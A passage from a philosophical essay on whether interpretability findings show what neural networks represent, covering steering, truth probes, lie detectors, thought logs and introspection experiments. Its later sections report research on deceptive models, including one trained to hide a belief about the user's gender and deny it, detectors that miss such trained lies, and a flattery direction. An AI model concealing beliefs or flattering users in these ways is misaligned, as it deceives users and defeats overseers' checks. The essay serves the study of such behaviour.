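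Egan objects that fictional objects can't cause anything, whereas representations are supposed to. That is a good reason to believe in the vehicles, but a fictionalist could accept the vehicles and treat only their contents as fiction. The two views then differ only over the truth of claims about content. A fictionalist thinks these claims are meant to describe facts but fail to, while Egan thinks they are correct or incorrect only relative to a gloss, so there is no further fact that they fail to describe. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, accordingly presents deflationism as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism.

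Mace and Roskies call realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". The pairing might be uneasy because people's interests also affect which vehicles they find. Nobody would have picked out the five circles without first thinking of the tokens as numbers. Egan could reply that removing the five frequencies showed that the network depends on the circles, however people found them.

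Rosa Cao's pragmatism gives representations a more secure status, based on their use. According to Richmond, Cao's *Putting Representations to Use* (2022) argues that whether a state is a representation depends on the explanatory context and on how scientists use it. A review by Baker and colleagues, including Cao, emphasises that the user may be the whole system, a part of it or someone outside it. For instance, an engineer could use a person's brain activity as a password and ignore what it represents to the rest of the brain. In the adding network, the last layer uses the third point on each circle, and researchers use the idea that this point stands for the sum to explain the network's answers. The last layer would not use a direction that merely correlated with the sum.

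Baker and colleagues also doubt that it matters whether a brain "really" has representations. It matters whether an animal is really in pain, because animal welfare depends on the answer, but they see little for neuroscience to gain from asking which of their three levels is the real kind of representation.

Richmond goes further and argues that scientists need no definition of representation. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears calculate astronomical relationships. Researchers say that its pin and slot represent an irregularity in the Moon's motion, which lets them use what they know about the Moon as a model of the gears. In the same way, thinking of a brain area as representing faces lets neuroscientists use the relation between facial features and faces as a model of what causes what in the brain. Nanda and his colleagues could similarly use the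 rotation of a circle as a model of a network.

This kind of explanation can work even if nobody knows what makes something a representation. Similarly, ecologists can explain a decline in fish by a loss of trees, although biologists have no agreed definition of a tree. Richmond's account would fail as a definition anyway, because one person's hippocampus, the brain region involved in navigation, is a good model of another's, but the two don't represent each other.

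Richmond treats misrepresentation as a kind of simplification. Mineralogists call a crystal imperfect if it deviates from the structure that interests them, and they often ignore the deviation. Similarly, a researcher explaining how the image model recognises horses might ignore φ's response to cows at night, but one studying how φ works in the dark would include it.

### Whether a representation needs a job

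William Ramsey makes a stricter demand, which philosophers call the job description challenge. He says a state should be called a representation only if it does something recognisably like what a map or a sentence does. Otherwise it only relays a cause, like the wire between a button and a doorbell. One of Ramsey's positive examples is a toy car that steers through an S-shaped tunnel with a rudder in a groove. The car gets through because the groove has the same shape as the tunnel. A critic, Tonneau, replied that by this standard a key represents a lock.

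We can apply Ramsey's demand to two networks that add. The first, a hypothetical network, has one unit for every pair of numbers, and each unit is a relay: the unit for 50 and 80 simply turns on the output 17. In the second, the Clock network, moving around a circle mirrors addition, and the network gets its answers right because of this match. Ramsey could say that only the Clock network represents numbers. Egan can't, since on her view vehicles become representations when a theorist assigns them contents, and a theorist could say that the first network's units represent sums. But she can still say that the networks use different algorithms, and on her view the algorithm belongs to the theory proper.

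Ramsey also wants the content of a state to be relevant to what the state causes. Egan thinks this reverses the relationship, because the content describes causes that were already there. When theorists say that the frog's state means "fly", they draw attention to what causes the state in the pond. When they say it means "frog food", they draw attention to what the state then does for the frog. She answers the complaint that nothing representational is left in her theory by saying that successful reductions often seem to lose their subject. Biochemists explained life without mentioning a vital force, and people who believed in one may have felt that the explanation left out life itself.

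Critics have answered deflationism with a dilemma, which Richmond finds in Neander, Ramsey, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. If being a representation is trivial, deflationism is hard to distinguish from the view that there are no representations. If it isn't, realists can make whatever Egan adds part of their own definition. Hutto and Myin's chapter, *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, argues that treating content as a convenient label removes the main reason for positing representations at all. Richmond avoids the dilemma because he offers no account of what a representation is. Egan's best answer is probably that people want to know how animals see and how models recognise horses, and an explanation that never mentions horses wouldn't answer those questions. That defends the way people talk, but Hutto and Myin could accept it and still deny that any state has content.

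William Bechtel thinks that Egan misdescribes what scientists do. After neuroscientists discovered place cells in rats, they found other cells that respond to direction and to boundaries. Bechtel thinks they were trying to find out what these cells represent. Egan replies that they found out what makes the cells fire and how this affects the rat's behaviour, and that calling this "representing a place" added nothing to the theory. Interpretability researchers often say they are trying to find out what a network's activations represent, and Egan could give them the same answer.

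### Two kinds of cell with one function

Heemskerk accepts Egan's rules for the theory proper and argues that content sometimes satisfies them. One rule is that scientists must use content to tell states apart, so that a change in content would change the system itself. The other is that something in nature, not the scientists' convenience, must determine the content.

Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described each face with 50 numbers. Half were for shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and half were for appearance, such as skin texture. A face cell's response was roughly the dot product of these numbers with the cell's own weights, much like a score on φ. Some cells gave most of their weight to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk argues that both kinds compute the same function, so Chang and Tsao must have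 distinguished them by content.

An obvious reply is that dot products with different weights are different functions. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, and that a list of them wouldn't explain how monkeys recognise faces unless we knew that one of the numbers measured, say, the width of the face. This seems right, but Egan's ecological component can include what the number measures without calling it content. The disagreement is then about whether the ecological component is specific enough.

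Heemskerk thinks that a state's content doesn't include everything that correlates with it. Faces usually appear together with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising a face. He limits a state's content to what the system can detect and what later parts of the system can decode. Suppose that a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signal respond to every rate above 50 as they would to 50. A scientist could use the cell's activity to tell the colours apart, but the animal couldn't, so on his view the difference isn't part of the cell's content.

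This limits how far scientists' interests can affect content, and interpretability researchers can check the limit by intervening on a network. But a deflationist can accept the limit as a causal fact about which correlations the system uses. Egan already requires a theorist to explain how the system uses a structure before assigning content to that structure. She and Heemskerk would then disagree mostly about whether to call the result "content".

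A funfair could use the adding network's outputs to keep track of 113 cabins on a big wheel, and an astronomer could use the same outputs for a cycle of 113 days. What the outputs stand for would change without any change to the network. Heemskerk could reply that the network encodes neither cabins nor days because it has no sensors for them. His choice of example matters because his argument works best for systems that detect things themselves, as the image model does. But he concedes that even in Chang and Tsao's study "face" is only a gloss, because they never defined it technically. By the same standard, "horse" would be a gloss on φ, and only a precise, measurable description of an outline might belong to the theory.

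### Predictions for new inputs

Content would clearly belong in the explanation if it let us predict something that the vector description did not. The training history of the adding network offers a test. Nanda and his colleagues trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and got most of the others wrong, and it answered the others correctly only after much more training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Someone who saw the early results on the training pairs might have said that the network represented the sum, and would then have wrongly expected it to add the other 8,900 or so pairs correctly. Someone who worked through the vector operations for a new pair at that stage would have predicted the network's actual answer, even if it was wrong.

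After a network groks addition modulo 113, the description "it represents the sum" predicts the right answers and is far shorter than a list of the 8,900 remaining answers, which would take about 61,000 bits. But "it computes addition modulo 113" is just as short and gives the same predictions, and Egan counts that description as part of the theory.

A claim about an internal state predicts more. If the third point represents the sum, we could swap the points for 50 + 80 and 3 + 14 without changing the answer, because both sums give 17. The vector description of a Clock network predicts this too, since the two points are identical. In a Pizza network, the midpoints for the two pairs are at different distances from the centre, 0.67 and 0.95 on a circle with k = 1. The vector description therefore predicts that swapping them would change how far the score for 17 exceeds the others, which we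 couldn't predict from knowing only that the state represents the sum.

A realist could reply that "represents the sum" describes what the Clock and the Pizza have in common, and lets a researcher predict the result of a swap in a third network without reading its weights. That is a good reason to keep such claims, since nobody could do the full calculation by hand for a model with billions of weights. But a deflationist can make the same prediction by saying that the state varies with the sum and that later layers use it to choose the answer.

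The image model is harder for Egan, because its vector description starts with pixels and doesn't specify which pixels a horse will produce. The claim "φ represents horses" seems to predict that φ will respond to the next horse, even one in snow. Egan has to get this prediction from the ecological component, for instance the fact that φ responds to a certain outline, which a horse in snow also has. But this fact is more informative than the label "horse", because it also predicts that φ may miss a horse that is lying down.

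A reader of Egan's summary objected that a theorist can't decide which correlations matter without already knowing what the system is for, and that "recognising animals" already describes it in terms of content. Egan agreed that people describe the capacity in such terms before they explain it, but denied that the explanation has to use them. She seems to be right about prediction, because a researcher who has chosen a correlation can test it without mentioning content. But the objection shows that a theory in Egan's sense depends on human interests. It includes φ's correlation with an outline and leaves out its correlation with the photographs' file size because somebody wanted to know how the model names animals.

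### What a deflationist can still say

Most of what interpretability researchers report about φ doesn't depend on a real content relation. A deflationist would have to treat some other claims differently.

| Claim | What a deflationist can do with it |
|---|---|
| Removing φ stops the model from answering "horse". | Keep it. |
| φ carries information about horses, and later layers use it. | Keep it. |
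| φ represents horses. | Keep it as a gloss, and say what it helps to explain. |
| The model answers "horse" because φ represents a horse. | Reword it: a horse raises φ, and a high φ raises the score for "horse". |
| Two models represent the same things. | Reword it: their states respond to the same things, or have the same relations to one another. |
| φ means "horse" and not "horse-like outline", whatever anyone wants to explain. | Withdraw it. |
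| φ would have its content even if nobody ever described the network. | Withdraw it. |

The table follows Egan, and the other views would treat "φ represents horses" differently. A fictionalist would keep saying it but consider it untrue. Cao would want the state to be useful in an explanation, and Richmond would ask only whether thinking of φ this way leads to a better model of the network.

The reworded claims may be more useful to an engineer than the originals. The original claim, that the model answers "horse" because φ represents a horse, doesn't show her what to test. The reworded version is that a horse's outline raises φ, and that a high φ raises the score for "horse". She can test each of these links separately, and she can also expect a cow with the same outline to get the same answer.

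## What changes for errors, rival labels, beliefs and lies

An engineer who treats content as a gloss can still raise or lower φ and predict what the model will answer. But unless she says what determines content, it is harder for her to call one of φ's responses a mistake, choose between labels that fit the same photographs, or find out whether a language model believes what it says.

### Steering two models towards "lightning"

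*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) contains an example of steering. The experimenters told two language models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, that a researcher might inject a concept into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. During the question, the experimenters added a vector for "lightning", which did not appear in the prompt, at eight times the average size of the activations. They also wrote the start of the answer, so each model only had to supply the word that the injected thought was about. Without the injection, "lightning" ranked 18,967th among Mamba-3's candidates for that word and 25,338th among Nemotron's. With it, "lightning" ranked first in both. Across all the concepts tried, the injected one ranked first in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron.

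The ranks would be the same whether the vector represented lightning, the word "lightning", a readiness to say that word, or nothing. The label is still useful because it suggests further experiments, such as adding the vector before a question about the weather and checking whether the answer mentions storms. But an engineer can run that experiment without knowing what makes the label correct, and a theory of content wouldn't explain why the method failed for 52 of Mamba-3's concepts.

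### A misfire or a messier meaning

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, and found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Text about the bridge and pictures of it activated the direction, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that other bridges can activate it too. We could say that the direction means the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes misfires, or that it means something broader, like "the Golden Gate Bridge or a bridge that resembles it".

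The two descriptions suggest different repairs. Suppose an engineer wants the image model to stop calling cows at night horses.

| | "φ misfired" | "φ has a messier meaning" |
|---|---|---|
| Where she looks for the fault | In the layers that compute φ | In the layers that use φ |
| What she tries first | Retrain the earlier layers until cows at night no longer activate φ | Leave φ alone and train the later layers to check for horns as well |
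| What could go wrong | Something else in the network may have relied on φ's response to both animals | The model will still misname a cow whose horns are out of sight |

She may not be able to retrain the model, for instance if she only uses φ to trigger an alarm for horses. On the 10,000 photographs, this alarm goes off 1,040 times, for 950 horses and 90 cows. Suppose the same layer has a direction for horns, which is active for 81 of these cows and, by mistake, for 19 of the horses. If she sets the alarm to go off only when φ is active and the horn direction isn't, it goes off for 931 horses and 9 cows. The share of correct alarms rises from 91% to 99%, but the alarm now misses those 19 horses.

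This repair can work only if the layer contains information that separates the two animals, whether or not φ misfired. If the information is there, the later layers can learn to use it, even if Millikan is right that φ was wrong about the cow. Training them can't recover information the layer lacks, even if Neander is right that φ was correct. The engineer would do better to start by investigating this with a probe for cows at night than by asking what φ means.

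She can also keep saying that φ misfired, as long as she means it responded in a way she or the model's developers didn't want. Without a theory of content, she can't say that φ was wrong by its own standard, but neither repair requires that.

### How finely to divide a direction

As a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, one direction may split into several. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting in 2023. For example, a larger dictionary might replace φ with one direction for daytime and another for night.

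| Direction | Horses that activate it | Cows at night that activate it | Share that are horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| φ-day | 700 | 0 | 100% |
| φ-night | 250 | 90 | 74% |

The label "horse" now fits φ-day perfectly and φ-night rather badly. The split has put all the doubtful cases in φ-night, but it hasn't settled whether φ-night means "horse" or "horse or cow".

Many researchers regard splitting as a problem because they assume that a network has one true set of features for a good method to find. Williams and colleagues question this assumption by comparing interpretability with biology. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a mechanism or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real. Williams and colleagues conclude that the best way to divide a network depends on whether researchers want to control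 its outputs, understand how it generalises, or detect deception.

A theory of content doesn't seem able to settle which direction is the vehicle, because it assigns a content to a vehicle somebody has already picked out. Dretske's definition, for instance, would apply to φ, φ-day and φ-night alike. A teleosemantic theory might do better, since it takes into account which direction training preserved for its effects. If the later layers treat φ-day and φ-night in exactly the same way, training didn't preserve the difference between them for its effects. But a researcher can find out whether the layers treat them the same way by raising each direction separately and comparing the outputs.

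So the purpose of the inquiry should decide the grain, within the limits that interventions set. Someone who wants to stop the model from naming horses can remove φ, while someone who wants to know why it fails at night needs the finer pair. Neither can count the network's concepts, because the number depends partly on the dictionary. According to the announcement of Templeton and colleagues' work, they had identified how "millions of concepts" were represented inside Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had 34 million directions, of which about 100 were active at a time. Chalmers reports that just under half of the directions seemed interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had a direction of their own, and he thinks a larger dictionary might have supplied some of the missing concepts.

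Chalmers also discusses a direction that is active when Claude flatters the user. It might stand for the concept of sycophancy, but a model can flatter people without having that concept, just as a person can. The direction might instead help cause the flattery, or be part of a goal of flattering. An engineer who only wants less flattery can reduce the activation along that direction and check whether the model flatters less. If she wants to know whether the model is flattering people on purpose, she has to decide between these descriptions, which requires knowing the model's goals and beliefs.

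### Probes for truth

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published a method for reading a language model's beliefs from its activations. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". About half were true. They recorded the activations of the model OPT 6.7b as it processed the statements, and trained a small nonlinear probe to predict from them whether each statement was true. To check that the probe hadn't just learned facts about one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. It did fairly well, and the paper's title claimed that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying".

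In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. These probes were also accurate, scoring up to 97% on statements about capital cities. Levinstein and Herrmann then inserted "not" into some of the statements, which reversed their truth values. The table gives the range over three layers.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
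|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, after training only on unnegated statements about other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after further training on the original statements and on negated statements about the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. A probe that ignored the word "not" would misclassify the negation of every statement it had classified correctly, so if it scored 81% on the original facts, it would score about 19% on their negations. The real probes fell somewhere between a probe that ignored "not" and one that handled it correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann think they had learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training statements.

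In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require labels for which statements are true. It looks for a pattern in the activations that follows the logic of truth, so that if "Paris is in France" gets a probability of 0.9, its negation gets about 0.1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they explain that truth isn't the only property that behaves this way. Most Westerners who believe a statement disbelieve its negation, so "believed by most Westerners" nearly fits the same pattern, as does "true in a certain imaginary world".

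Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets that included negated statements. They also tested whether a model uses the direction their probes found. They prompted it to classify statements such as "Paris is in France" as true or false, changed its activations along that direction, and checked whether its answers changed to match. This test provides better evidence than probe accuracy alone. But the directions seemed to differ between some closely related groups of statements, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that a model represents the truth of several kinds of statement without a single direction for truth.

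A later paper, *Truth is Universal*, reports a classifier that overcomes the problem with negation. It distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and detects more complex, realistic lies with 95% accuracy. If those figures hold up, negation is no longer the main obstacle. Properties that resemble truth remain a problem, because a dataset can include negations and still fail to separate truth from what most people believe.

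### True, widely believed or likely to be asserted

Five statements are enough to separate three of the contents that a "truth direction" might have.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Likely to be asserted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rome is the name of a country. | No | No | No |
| Rome is not the name of a country. | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody needs telling |
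| Scandium has the atomic number 21. | Yes | No, because most people have no opinion | Yes, in chemistry books |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | No | Yes, by many people | Yes |

A researcher who trains a probe only on statements like the first two can't tell which of the three properties it has learned. The third statement suggests a possible reason the early probes failed on negations. If they had partly learned how likely people are to write a sentence, they would have scored many true negations too low.

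Researchers can separate some rivals by adding statements like the last three. But *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that they can train and test a probe only on claims whose truth is settled, which excludes "humans have free will" and predictions about the world economy in 2050. On settled claims, truth mostly coincides with what scientists accept and with what a person can easily verify online. The claims on which these properties differ are often the ones where people most want to know a model's beliefs.

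The choice of label affects how we judge the model. Suppose a language model tells someone that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and activation along the supposed truth direction is high. If the direction tracks what the model takes to be true, the model is sincere but mistaken. If it tracks what people widely believe, the high activation is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model is sincere. If it tracks what the model is likely to assert, activation will also be high whenever the model is about to lie, so a lie detector based on it would miss every lie.

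An experiment can rule out the third possibility without any theory of content. A researcher instructs the model to lie about facts it normally gets right and checks whether the direction follows the facts or the lie. She can test the second possibility in a similar way, using popular myths.

### Four criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four criteria that a state should meet to count as belief-like:

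1. Accuracy: when researchers decode the state, it is mostly right about statements on which they expect the model to have true beliefs.
2. Coherence: it is roughly consistent, works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
3. Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
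4. Use: the model uses the state in the way a belief should be used when it works out what to write.

A state can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy is included because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since someone could train a model entirely on falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Uniformity is included mainly because it helps researchers. If a model marked truth differently for every subject, it might still track the truth, but nobody could use a probe trained on cities to find out what the model believes about job applicants.

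A state that tracked what most people believe could do well on the first three criteria, so the use criterion matters a lot. In an example from the paper, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers change its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the state guides its advice as a belief would.

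We can adapt this example to choose between the labels "true" and "widely believed". Suppose the model's state for the saying about lightning is high, and a hiker asks whether it is safe to shelter under a tree that lightning has already struck. If the model says yes because of that state, the state is functioning as a belief. If the model warns the hiker to keep away but still repeats the saying when asked for popular beliefs, the state seems to track other people's opinions.

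This test assumes the model is trying to give good advice. True beliefs also help a model that is trying to mislead people, but it would use them differently. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this makes it harder to test whether a model uses its beliefs than whether it uses grammatical information, where a researcher knows that changing "people" from plural to singular should change "are" to "is".

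The criteria aren't a theory of content. They don't explain what makes a state about Paris rather than some other city, because the content comes from an English sentence that researchers give the model. The researchers then look for a sign of whether the model takes the sentence to be true. This works well for checking a belief that somebody has already put into words, but it doesn't help researchers find one that nobody has thought of.

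### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something false that one doesn't believe, and deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. As Williams and colleagues point out, a footballer's feint deceives without asserting anything, and a novelist writes falsehoods without lying. On this definition of lying, a model can lie only if it can believe and assert things, and many philosophers doubt that it can do either.

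Some experiments avoid the problem with a simpler definition. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data from the Liars' Bench collection and counts a reply as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Anyone can apply this definition by comparing two answers. But it covers only lies a model tells on instruction, and people worry more about a model that has learned during training to conceal something.

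*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may therefore not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or learned to produce the words as a reflex. False beliefs and lies presumably call for different remedies. A model with a false belief needs better information, but a liar already has it, and giving it more may only help it lie well. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

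For lies on instruction, they tested 31 models on trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, this time using one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. For lies from training, they made 13 models with hidden behaviour. Each model wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, which mentioned the hidden belief, and then denied that belief in its answer. One of them assumed that the user was a woman. Translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine "allée". When someone asked it directly, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, and then said it had no information about the user's gender.

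Three of their detectors used only activations or the probabilities of particular answers. On lies that the models told on instruction, these detectors had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On lies from training, two of the detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the third, a new kind of probe, fell to 0.65. A language model that read the chains of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the chains of thought to verify the beliefs.

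They see a circularity that is hard to avoid. To show that a detector has missed a lie, a researcher must already know that the model believes otherwise, and finding that out is itself a way of detecting the lie. A test can therefore include only lies that some method can detect. They also re-examined an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of honest answers. After they corrected an error in how its developers had set the threshold, it caught only 73.2%.

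Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can help an auditor, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying in particular. This doesn't require a theory of content, since a detector is useful if it goes off often enough when something is wrong. The strong hope is that a detector can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. They consider this well out of reach for current methods.

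The strong hope depends on content in a way the weak one doesn't. Someone could object that the model with the hidden belief about gender represents only that, in the role it has learned, the user counts as a woman. It would still choose "allée", but it would be less clear whether its denial was a lie. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria could help decide, for example by testing whether the assumption also guides the model in unrelated tasks. Cooney and colleagues ran tests like this, and their models carried the assumption into new tasks much more reliably than earlier models of the same kind. That makes it more plausible that the model simply represents the user as a woman, though it doesn't rule out the other description.

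### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers thinks that safety researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a model. If directions for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell these apart, researchers have to find the whole proposition. They also need to know the model's attitude to it, such as whether the model believes that a war has started or wants one to start. Chalmers calls the search for these propositions and attitudes propositional interpretability.

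Chalmers proposes, as a goal, a thought log, which is a running list of a system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes one thing also believes, in a sense, that either it or any other thing is true, so the list would be endless. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are currently active, or those that matter most.

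Current methods could supply parts of the log. Meng and colleagues located the layer in which a language model seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see it. But when prompted for the name of a tower in Rome, the model didn't output "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not given it a robust belief. Feng and colleagues built probes that detect a name and a country in a model's activations, test whether the two belong together, and output a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". These methods deal with states that resemble beliefs, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend ordinary probes to goals. Chains of thought can mention goals, but they are often inaccurate about the reasons for a model's answer.

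A full theory of what gives states their content would in principle let researchers derive the log from a description of the network and its surroundings. Chalmers doesn't think anyone is close to one, but he expects partial theories to be possible for certain systems or attitudes. Accounts based on information seem to work well for perception, and those based on use for abstract concepts like addition, so a partial theory could rely on each where it works best. He also thinks researchers can avoid arguing about whether a model has a mind by speaking of models and goals in a wide sense, in which even a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

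This seems right for chess, where the rules determine what counts as moving the queen to f8. It is harder to say how much theory is needed for a log entry such as "Goal: the user does not find out". A similar entry, "Goal: the user does not get upset", might also fit everything the model has done so far. The two goals would lead to different actions if the user could find out without getting upset, and researchers can set up such a case and see what the model does. A partial theory would therefore be good enough for safety if it distinguished the contents that would lead a model to act differently, even if it left others undecided. But the cases that matter most may be impossible to set up in advance, and researchers would then have to rely on whichever account of content they had used to write the log.

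### Asking the model

A thought log would be much easier to keep if models could report their own states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether they can. He told several of Anthropic's Claude models that he might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. In one trial with Claude Opus 4.1, he injected the difference between its activations for text in capital letters and its activations for a control text. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. The two best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at a suitable layer and injection strength.

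Lindsey requires four things of genuine introspective awareness:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state it describes.
3. The influence is internal, so the model doesn't just read its earlier words and draw a conclusion.
4. The model registers the state as a state of its own before or while reporting it.

Lindsey explains the fourth requirement with an example in which someone pushes a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that word has become likely. The "lightning" experiment has the same limitation, since its experimenters supplied the "yes" and most of the sentence, and they don't claim that it shows spontaneous detection. Lindsey first asks whether the model notices anything and then asks what it is, which provides some indirect evidence that the model meets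 the fourth requirement. He doesn't claim to have shown this directly, and he stresses that his models usually fail.

In another experiment, he put the word "bread" into a model's response where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected a vector for "bread" into its activations from before that response, it called the word intentional. So whether the model called the word intentional depended partly on its earlier activations.

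Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect a change without access to its content. They repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 54% of the trials with usable answers in its best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 14% in any layer. Llama's highest figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 control trials without one.

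Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. If it had partial access to the content, we would expect related mistakes, such as "storm" for "lightning". Wrong guesses also came earlier, after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected it into the later layers. They conclude that the model first detects something unusual, and that continued steering then sometimes makes it produce the right word.

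Even the detection is less specific than it looks. At one setting where Qwen often reported injected thoughts, it also claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands. It reported injections more often than it claimed to feel hands, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it has some ability to introspect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) mentions the worry that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input.

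*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence on the other side. The model it tested, a smaller version of Qwen, almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept. After the model read a document arguing that introspection in AI is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. The mutual information between the nine injected concepts and those recovered rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give about 3.2 bits, so the model's responses carried some, but far from all, of the information about which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering makes the injected word more likely whether or not the model recognizes the concept, and that this experiment doesn't clearly separate that effect from recognition.

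The two sides can have this dispute without agreeing on a theory of content. Whether a model detects an injection is a yes-or-no question, and researchers can check its answers against trials with no injection. To judge whether it identifies the concept, they need a correct answer, which they take from the texts used to make the vector. People might disagree about whether a vector made from texts about bread means "bread" or "food", but no theory would make "apple" the right answer for a vector made from texts about lightning. If Lederman and Mahowald are correct, a model's report could at most add a line to the thought log saying that something unusual had happened, and researchers would have to find out what it was by other means.
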